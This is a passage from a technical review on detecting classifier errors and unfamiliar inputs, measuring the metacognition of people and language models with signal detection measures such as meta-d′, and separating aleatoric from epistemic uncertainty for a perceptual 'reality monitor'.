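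Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. No score consistently beat softmax, and repeating the main comparisons with two other network designs gave the same result. Averaging the predictions of several networks made the labels more accurate but didn't consistently make the remaining errors easier to detect. An AUROC above 0.75 was achievable on every dataset, but many errors still went undetected at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

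TrustScore, one of the nine, uses the hidden features. It divides the distance to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. Like any score based on distances between features, it is limited by how the network arranges them. It worked well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and on X-rays showing signs of pneumonia, where the classes were less well separated in the features.

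Zhu and colleagues applied OOD methods to failure prediction directly. These are their AUROCs for telling right labels from wrong ones with a ResNet110 classifier:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Softmax after outlier exposure | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Top logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ODIN | 0.795 | 0.690 |

All the scores are above chance, but the ones designed for OOD detection do worse than the others. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in classifiers trained on ImageNet and in two other network designs, though the gaps varied between designs. Methods that improve calibration also often made the scores worse at predicting errors. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than fully certain, lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 0.901 to 0.814.

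### Why the two tasks come apart

The best rule for withholding a label depends on how likely the label is to be right, while the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs depends on where the inputs came from. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and no answer costs *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The most probable label is wrong with probability 1 − max<sub>k</sub> *p*(*k* | *x*), so answering is worthwhile when

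$$\max_k p(k \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, which needs the true class probabilities, but the softmax only estimates them. For OOD detection, the best rule is instead a threshold on the likelihood ratio between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The two rules can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose two classes are equally common and a single hidden feature is normally distributed in each, with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. At *h* = 0 the classes are equally likely, so any label is wrong half the time, but the density of familiar inputs is at its maximum, 0.242. At *h* = 4 the more likely label is right for 99.97% of familiar inputs, but their density is only 0.0022. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the range, an ideal OOD detector would reject *h* = 4 before *h* = 0, while an ideal failure predictor would reject *h* = 0 first.

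Another disadvantage of energy is that a strong rival class improves an input's score even though it makes a mistake more likely. Softmax confidence avoids this problem and can also detect unfamiliar inputs whose features lie between the known classes, which is how Zhu and colleagues explain its respectable results on both tasks.

One classifier can do well at both predicting failures and detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though the ideal rules for the two tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to reach "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. This training improved failure prediction, and the networks also detected unfamiliar inputs well.

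### Results from 2026

Li and colleagues test both tasks together. A system can use two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the label is right, and it answers only if both reach their thresholds. Accepting an unfamiliar picture or a wrong label counts as an error. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 on mixtures of familiar pictures with near-OOD or far-OOD ones.

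| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy alone | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Softmax and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

Softmax is the best of the three single scores in every column but one. Replacing it with the Mahalanobis distance works poorly on CIFAR-100, but combining the two helps on ImageNet.

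These results somewhat overstate the benefit of a second score. For each level of coverage, Li and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest risk on the test data, so adding a score can't make the result worse. An engineer has to choose thresholds before seeing the test data. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested with handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, which is high when a system accepts most of the familiar pictures and few of the labels it accepts are wrong. F1 was 24.4 out of 100 for softmax, 24.9 for an OOD score and 26.0 for the two together. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the two together would have reached 31.9.

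Two other studies favour softmax on ordinary pictures. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared five scores on a single ResNet-18. The confidence-based scores matched or beat both feature-distance scores on every ranking measure, and a combination of three signals did worse when there was little data for setting its threshold. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studied a score that checks whether a label survives small changes to the picture, such as rotation or blur. In 201 evaluations, this consistency score detected errors on unaltered pictures less well than softmax for every family of models. With one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

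Kalita and Singh explain this by the margin, the gap between the top two logits. A change to the picture can alter the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap:

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where Δ is the list of changes in the logits. Stable labels therefore tend to be ones with a large margin, which the original logits already show. Among pictures with similar margins, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. Consistency did help with some noisy pictures, where confidence was misleading, but the benefit didn't carry over to other kinds of alteration.

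### Label errors and unreliable states

Failure prediction is closer to the theory's question than OOD detection is, because whether a label is right depends on how the system's output relates to the world. A reality monitor should accept the state produced by the brightened cat if that state still represents a cat, however odd the picture, but flag the state that led the classifier to call an ordinary picture of a frog a ship. Correctness is also specific to the system, since another network might label the same frog correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, likewise treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

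Some evidence suggests that wrong labels go with unusual internal states. Guérin and colleagues plotted the hidden features of CIFAR-10 training pictures. The classifier had mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 pictures, and these tended to lie outside the compact clusters formed by the others. Because such plots can mislead, the researchers also tested the idea on a detector that draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them. Leaving mislabelled pictures out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed the share of rejections that were justified.

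But a correct label can come from an unreliable state. If the road ahead of the car with the failed camera happens to be empty, the leftover features give the correct label. A failure-prediction benchmark would reward a monitor for accepting that label, but a reality monitor should reject the features that produced it. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to call anything on open water a ship will label many ships correctly without representing their hulls.

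A wrong label can also come from a state that is accurate in what it represents. If the dataset labels the dog on the sofa only as "dog", the answer "sofa" counts as an error, however well the network represents both. In the example with one hidden feature, inputs at *h* = 0 all produce the same state, and half of them get the wrong label. A monitor that reads only that feature could not separate the right labels from the wrong ones. It could at best indicate that the state is poor evidence for either class, which is equally true for all of these inputs.

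*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the network's internal state. It notes that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes monitoring a system's input, its output and its "situation representation", and that the third still lacks an established method. The monitor checks whether the representation contains the meaningful features that the network's output has been shown to rely on, and discards the output if they are missing. An ordinary-looking picture can fail this check even when the output is confident. A failure-prediction benchmark would penalise the monitor for discarding an output that happened to be right, although monitoring the situation representation requires rejecting such lucky guesses. Passing the check still doesn't establish that the features are true of the scene,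 since a picture of a dog can produce all the features of a cat in the network's representation.

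## How can a machine's confidence be tested as human metacognition is tested?

Psychologists test metacognition, a person's ability to judge their own thinking, by collecting confidence ratings for many decisions and measuring how well the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones. Failure-prediction benchmarks do much the same with classifiers. Psychologists also correct for task difficulty, which lets them compare a person's confidence with the best confidence the person's evidence could support.

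### Signal detection theory

Suppose an observer looks at many pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and names the animal every time. Signal detection theory assumes that each picture produces a single number *x*, the internal evidence, which tends to be higher for dogs. Because of noise, *x* follows one normal distribution for cats and another for dogs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means, *d*′ ("d prime"), measures how well the observer can tell the animals apart. The observer answers "dog" whenever *x* is above a criterion *c*.

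Nobody can read *x* off a person directly, but two proportions are enough to estimate *d*′ and *c*. The hit rate *H* is the share of dogs that the observer calls dogs, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of cats that the observer calls dogs. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share *p* of the distribution below it. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

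With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, *z*(*H*) is 0.84 and *z*(*F*) is −0.84, so *d*′ is 1.68 and *c* is 0, halfway between the means. A second observer with equally good evidence but more willingness to say "dog", with *c* at −0.5, would have 91% hits and 37% false alarms. This observer would be right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the first, but *d*′ would still be 1.68 because it measures ability separately from bias.

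### Type-2 performance and meta-d′

Hits and false alarms describe judgements about the world, so *d*′ is a type-1 measure. For type-2 performance, researchers count how often the observer is highly confident when right (type-2 hits) and when wrong (type-2 false alarms). Each point on the confidence scale can serve as the boundary between low and high confidence, and plotting the resulting pairs of rates gives the type-2 ROC curve. The area under this curve is the type-2 AUROC, which is also used in research on failure prediction. A rater's general tendency towards high or low confidence does not affect the score, which is why Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer it to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

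The type-2 AUROC still depends on how well the observer does the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who can't tell the stimuli apart. Half of this person's answers are right, but only by luck, so no confidence rating could distinguish them from the wrong ones. The following table gives the best possible type-2 AUROC for an unbiased observer whose confidence is the distance between *x* and the criterion.

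| *d*′ | Answers right | Best type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 1.68 | 80% | 0.76 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.90 |

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, the same Lau who developed perceptual reality monitoring theory, introduced meta-*d*′ in 2012 to deal with this. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the real observer gave. Take the observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and suppose that the ratings have a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 when 0.76 was possible. An ideal observer with a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 would have a *d*′ of 1.0, so the real observer's meta-*d*′ is 1.0. Dividing it by *d*′ gives the M-ratio:

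$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.0}{1.683} = 0.59$$

In practice, researchers fit meta-*d*′ to all the ratings instead of looking up one area in a table. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence. The ratio doesn't show how the evidence was lost, because extra noise in the evidence and inconsistent use of the rating scale both lower the ratio.

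In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) applied the same checks to the M-ratio and 16 other measures. Five are basic measures: meta-*d*′, the type-2 AUROC, two kinds of correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Ten more compare each basic measure with the value signal detection theory predicts, as a ratio or a difference. The last two come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong.

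Rahnev tested whether the measures respond to the quality of confidence by altering real data, lowering the confidence rating on some right answers and raising it on some wrong ones. In a dataset with 3,000 trials per person, average meta-*d*′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. All 17 measures fell. Biases in answering or rating affected them only weakly, but many of the measures depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that people's scores on one occasion poorly predicted their scores on another. This matters less for machines, which can complete tens of thousands of trials. A more serious limitation is that all six of Rahnev's datasets came from tasks with two possible answers, because most of the measures apply only to such tasks.

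### Two-choice tasks for language models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured meta-*d*′ for three large language models using only two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in the first task, whether it came from speech or writing in the second, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it in the third. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

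| Task | Model | *d*′ | Meta-*d*′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral-Medium | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral-Medium | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
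| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral-Medium | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so all the models lost some of their evidence between the answer and the rating. The table also illustrates why the correction matters. GPT-5's type-2 AUROC varied from 0.726 to 0.874 across the tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so most of the variation came from the difficulty of the tasks. The two measures can even disagree about which of two results is better. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher type-2 AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio. (The AUROCs are also lower than an ideal observer's partly because the models used few points of the scale in the second and third tasks.)

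In a separate experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one kind of wrong answer would be especially risky. The models usually became more reluctant to give that answer. GPT-5's criterion in the speech-or-writing task moved from −0.13 to −1.21 when one answer was risky, and to 1.00 when the other was. So the models adjust their decisions to the stakes, which is consistent with the fifth requirement of a reality monitor, but the experiment didn't test whether a judgement of confidence produces the adjustment.

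### The disagreement about question answering

Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the M-ratio is meaningless for open-ended questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia can give any answer rather than choosing between two, so there is no *d*′ for the denominator. Researchers can still calculate a ratio by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and high confidence as the response "right". But then *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and the M-ratio comes out near 1 however well or badly confidence tracks correctness.

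Suppose that one model's confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the means two standard deviations apart, and that another model's means are only half a standard deviation apart. The forced method gives the first model a *d*′ and meta-*d*′ of 2, and the second 0.5 for both. Each has an M-ratio of 1, although the first model's confidence separates right from wrong answers far better. The ratio moves away from 1 only when the distributions depart from the assumed shape. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by forced M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by a measure of unequal variance, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

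Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper had used the M-ratio themselves. The current one replaces it with a measure from information theory:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The numerator is how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the denominator is that uncertainty before the confidence is known. A value of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it reveals every error.

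Cacioli applied this measure to four small open-weight models, which each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, the measure ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama-3's accuracy from 48% to 74%, but Gemma-2's only from 63% to 80%. For all four models, confidence was least informative on questions about science and technology.

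Cacioli also withdrew an earlier finding that more accurate models have less informative confidence. The program that marked the answers often missed correct ones inside longer sentences. It had rejected 53% of the answers that people judged correct from one model and 26% from another. With better marking, the relation weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions.

The new measure is well defined for any task, but it doesn't correct for difficulty as the M-ratio does. Even an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1.68 would score only about 0.14, because much of the uncertainty about correctness comes from noise that no monitor could filter out. With a *d*′ of 3, an ideal observer would score about 0.32. The gap between Gemma-2 and Llama-3 could therefore be due to how much evidence each model had rather than how well its confidence tracked that evidence. No *d*′ is available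 for open-ended questions, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Cacioli's objection does not apply to Servajean and Servajean, who calculated *d*′ from the sentences and the answers without using the confidence ratings. They too warn that relabelling open-ended answers as right or wrong may break the method's assumptions. The objection does apply to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of how the confidence scale affects language models' confidence ratings. Dai and Wang tested models on four-choice questions, arithmetic problems and questions that invite common misconceptions, and calculated *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same proportions of confident right and wrong answers, at different thresholds.

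Dai and Wang's most striking finding, which doesn't depend on that calculation, is that the three most common ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 100 on 68% of the questions but got only 79% of those right. A scale from 0 to 20 raised every model's M-ratio, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered these two to 0.69 and 0.43. The wording of the scale probably affects the quality of the ratings, but an M-ratio of 0.92 here can't mean that 92% of the evidence reached the confidence report.

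### Which image classifiers have a meta-d′?

Meta-*d*′ is well defined for an image classifier that has exactly two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia in chest X-rays, and gives a graded confidence score. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet have too many classes. An engineer could show a CIFAR-10 classifier only cats and dogs and compare only those two logits, but this would test a decision the classifier doesn't normally make. The type-2 AUROC and Cacioli's measure can be used for its usual decisions, but both vary with the difficulty of the task.

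Meta-*d*′ also requires every stimulus to belong to one of the two classes, which excludes a teapot. If the classes were instead "familiar" and "unfamiliar", the anomaly score would be the evidence *x* for a judgement about where the picture came from. The AUROC on an OOD benchmark is therefore a type-1 measure. Testing a detector's metacognition would need a second score for how likely each "familiar" or "unfamiliar" classification is to be right.

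Even in the two-class case, a classifier can get a perfect M-ratio for a trivial reason. If the logits are *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the maximum softmax probability is

$$\max_k p(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|f_1 - f_2|}}$$

The sign of *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> determines the label, and its size determines the confidence. Softmax confidence therefore measures how far the evidence is from the criterion, as confidence does in an ideal observer. If the logit difference follows the two normal distributions that the theory assumes, the M-ratio is 1, even though the classifier has no component that examines its own states.

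*METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026), a software package for these measures, includes a simulation that does this with random numbers. In each of 800 trials, the program adds noise to a signal, answers according to the sign of the result, and uses the size of the result to assign one of four confidence levels. The output has a *d*′ of 1.93, a meta-*d*′ of 1.84 and an M-ratio of 0.955, which is higher than any of the language models reached in the two-choice tasks. The program can score this well without a monitor because the M-ratio measures how much of the evidence reaches the confidence score, regardless of how it gets there.

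Some psychologists think human confidence involves more than this. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes a proposal by Fleming and Daw in which metacognition is a second process, distinct from the one that makes the decision but coupled with it. A separate process can easily do worse than a direct readout, since it may receive a noisy copy of the evidence, so a low M-ratio doesn't prove that a monitor is missing. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, would probably have a lower M-ratio than softmax in a two-class classifier, because much of what it measures has nothing to do with which label is right.

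An M-ratio well above 1 would be more revealing, because it would suggest that the confidence score used information that the decision had not, so a readout of the decision evidence couldn't explain the score. But the extra information might concern only the difficulty of the picture, and the score could still fail to distinguish signals from the camera from those generated inside the system.

### Confident about imagined signals

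People's confidence can be insensitive in the same way. In the experiments on confidence and imagery, Dijkstra and colleagues asked participants to detect faint tilted stripes in flickering noise. While they looked, participants imagined the same stripes in some blocks, stripes at right angles to them in others, and nothing in the rest. After each two-second display, they reported whether stripes had been on the screen, then rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain". The analysis included 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

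Imagining the same stripes made people more likely to report seeing them. The criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, where *d*′ did not change significantly. An observer with the average values from the second experiment would report stripes on 11% of blank trials without imagery and on 13% with it. Dijkstra and colleagues interpret this as imagery adding to the sensory evidence, which has the same effect on the answers as lowering the criterion.

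If people could tell on each trial that imagery was inflating the evidence, they should have been less confident when they reported stripes and more confident when they reported none. The researchers therefore estimated how far the evidence had to be from the decision criterion, in each direction, before people became highly confident. In their simulation of full insight, the two distances differ by 0.4. With no insight, they are equal, because the boundaries for high confidence move with the decision criterion.

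The estimated differences were −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). These results rule out the simulated full insight, even after allowing for the second experiment's smaller shift in criterion, which would make the expected difference there about 0.24. But the intervals are wide enough that partial insight remains possible. Simpler comparisons of the ratings were less clear. In the second experiment, people were more confident when they reported stripes while imagining them, as expected without insight, but the corresponding effect in the first was not significant.

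Ordinary metacognition was not significantly worse during imagery in either experiment. In the first, the 95% interval for the M-ratio was 0.53 to 0.67 without imagery and 0.47 to 0.65 with matching imagery. In the second, the intervals were 0.44 to 0.59 and 0.37 to 0.55. People's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as usual, but they didn't adjust it for the part of the signal they had produced themselves.

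The M-ratio couldn't have revealed the problem, because its designers made it insensitive to bias, and imagery acts like a bias. The same would happen in a two-class classifier if activity injected into its hidden features raised the "dog" logit by 1 for every picture. The classifier would call more cats dogs, and with greater confidence, but *d*′, meta-*d*′ and the M-ratio would stay the same.

Participants did have some insight once the task was over. In the second experiment, they rated how imagining the same stripes had affected their answers, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it had made them much more likely to report stripes. The average rating was 68. However, the ratings were not significantly correlated with the size of the actual effect or with participants' confidence during the task. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on general knowledge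 about imagination, which wouldn't help them judge a particular signal.

Engineers could run a version of this experiment on a machine by injecting activity on some trials and checking whether its confidence compensates for it. Softmax confidence would fail, since the injected activity changes the logit difference that determines both the label and the confidence. To pass, a confidence score would have to use information about the activity's source that isn't in the logit difference.

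## Which kind of uncertainty must a reality monitor track?

Researchers usually divide the uncertainty in a model's prediction into an aleatoric part, due to noise or ambiguity in the data, and an epistemic part, due to what the model has not learned. Both parts concern which label is correct. A reality monitor also has to determine whether the activity that produced the label came from something present in the world, and a system can be wrong about this even when it is certain of the label.

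### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by imagining someone who knows the true probability of every label for every input. That person has no epistemic uncertainty, but still can't tell whether a blurred picture shows a cat or a dog if such pictures show each half the time. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. More pictures from the same source should reduce epistemic uncertainty, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* rejects it as a measure of unfamiliarity for that reason. More pictures don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but an extra measurement might, such as a second photograph of the same animal from another angle.

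The division therefore depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so from their standpoint, some of the uncertainty that others attribute to chance is a lack of knowledge.

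The standard way to measure the two parts uses entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible labels. It is 1 bit for an even choice between two labels and 0 when one label is certain. Let θ stand for one of the models that might be right, given the training data. Then

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(Y \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

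The total is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The epistemic term, the mutual information, measures how far those predictions differ from their average. With two models and two labels, the sum works out as follows, in bits:

| Probability of "dog" from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
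| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The average of the two models' predictions doesn't distinguish ambiguity from disagreement. It is 0.5 when both models output 0.5, which indicates that the picture is ambiguous. It is also 0.5 when one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, in which case both are fully confident and at least one is wrong.

### Which detectors measure which kind?

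A deep ensemble puts the formula into practice. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, then treat the trained networks as the models that might be right. Training takes a lot of computation, so most ensembles have only five to ten members.

The formula measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between networks, so it counts all of a single network's uncertainty as aleatoric. Softmax confidence is therefore closest to a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, though it can also drop on unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance is closer to epistemic uncertainty, because a network has learned little about inputs whose features lie far from the training features. The energy score would also be closer to epistemic uncertainty if low energy reliably indicated a familiar input, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

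Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, get both estimates from one network. They fit a Gaussian to the hidden features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, and treat a low density as high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax supplies the aleatoric estimate. The main departure from the Mahalanobis detector is in how they train the network. As *probly* (2026) explains, constraints on the layers make the features roughly preserve distances between inputs:

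$$c_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; c_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for some positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂. The lower limit should make it harder for a dog to end up with exactly the features of a cat. But it applies to distances between pictures, and two pictures of one cat may differ more than a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of handwritten digits. As the training sets grew, the average feature density of the test images rose, while the softmax entropy stayed about the same. This is what we would expect if feature density tracks epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy tracks aleatoric uncertainty.

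### Do the estimates match their names?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a learner has no information about a picture, every probability of "dog" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty ought to be epistemic, but mutual information counts only 0.28 bits as epistemic and leaves 0.72 bits as aleatoric. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the probability must be either 0 or 1 and both are equally plausible. A learner in that position already has the information that the label isn't a matter of chance.

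Their experiments also gave mixed results. When they reduced pictures to 3 × 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate from an ensemble of ten networks rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate stayed very low even though accuracy collapsed. In most of their tests the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, unlike the softmax entropy in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment. When they showed irregular polygons to networks trained on rectangles, both estimates rose for the ensemble, but almost all of the increase was epistemic for a method that samples variations of one trained network.

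Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked images in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and networks learn less about them. But Mucsányi and colleagues, using a related decomposition, estimated that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. *Position* (2025), which reviews several such results, reports that aleatoric estimates detect OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

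Using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty worked better than using a single formula. The Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a picture's label, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. It was also best at detecting mildly corrupted pictures, but the researchers had fitted it to corruptions of that strength, which gave it an unfair advantage that disappeared with slightly stronger ones. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which relies on a similar idea, came last on the mild corruptions with an AUROC of 0.675.

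The question is hard partly because "uncertainty" refers to several quantities. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), people often want to know how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data. Mutual information only estimates this reduction, and the estimate can be far off.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its usual definition as uncertainty that more data can reduce. Suppose every training example has input 0 and a label set by a coin flip. For input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the training data. Before anyone sees an example with input 1, its label is uncertain by one bit. The measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic, since knowing the hidden bit would settle the label. But more training examples never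 reduce it, although a single example with input 1, which is outside the training distribution, removes it completely.

An ensemble may not reveal this epistemic uncertainty. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, across many values of the hidden bit. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats throughout training, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats early on to 0.00035 at the end, because every network had learned the same hedged prediction. Ensemble members can also disagree for irrelevant reasons. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the training data are the same.

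Young's example resembles the problem of the car with the failed camera. If all the training data come from working cameras, more hours of driving won't show what the hidden features are like after a failure. Engineers would have to collect data from failed cameras.

### Ambiguous but real, clear but unreal

Even perfect estimates of both kinds of uncertainty would not be enough for a reality monitor. Suppose the car's system has learned from many examples of animals at dusk that a certain kind of silhouette is equally likely to be a cat or a dog.

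| Case | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Does a present stimulus cause the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar silhouette at dusk, cat or dog | High | Low | Yes |
| An animal of an unknown species in daylight | Varies | High | Yes |
| A dog in a clear frame left over from a minute ago | Low | Low | No |

A monitor that rejected states with high aleatoric uncertainty would discard the silhouette, although an animal really is there. The state is reliable if it represents a small animal by the road, but right only half the time if it represents a dog. A monitor that rejected states with high epistemic uncertainty would discard the unknown species.

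The leftover frame is the more serious problem. Every member of an ensemble could label it "dog" with near certainty, and neither estimate includes information about when the picture arrived.

### The probability of an external cause

A monitor could instead estimate the probability that a present stimulus caused the activity. Suppose a group of neurons, or a hidden feature in a network, has activity *a*. When nothing is there, *a* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When a stimulus is present, the mean is 2 and the variance is still 1. If the two situations are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

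$$P(\text{stimulus} \mid a) = \frac{e^{-(a-2)^2/2}}{e^{-(a-2)^2/2} + e^{-a^2/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2a - 2)}}$$

An activity of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that a stimulus is present. This probability depends on how common stimuli are. If a stimulus were present only one time in ten, the same activity would give 0.45.

The answer also depends on the noise model. Suppose the baseline rises by 1, perhaps because a sensor has warmed up, so that the means become 1 without a stimulus and 3 with one. An activity of 2 is now exactly halfway between them, and the true probability is 0.50. A monitor that still uses the old noise model will continue to give 0.88. If it accepts any signal with a probability above 0.5, it will now accept half of the signals that are pure noise, compared with 16% before. (Michel proposes that people make a similar error when their sensory neurons become more excitable.)

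In this example, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still apply, but to the cause of the activity instead of the label. Suppose a monitor initially assigns equal probability to the old and the raised baseline. After an activity of 2, it should give a probability of 0.68. Its total uncertainty about the cause is 0.90 bits, of which 0.77 come from the overlap between noise and signal and 0.13 from uncertainty about the baseline. The usual decomposition would give neither number, because its *Y* is the label. The monitor with the outdated noise model has no epistemic uncertainty about the baseline, because its model includes only one.

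### How brains estimate their own noise

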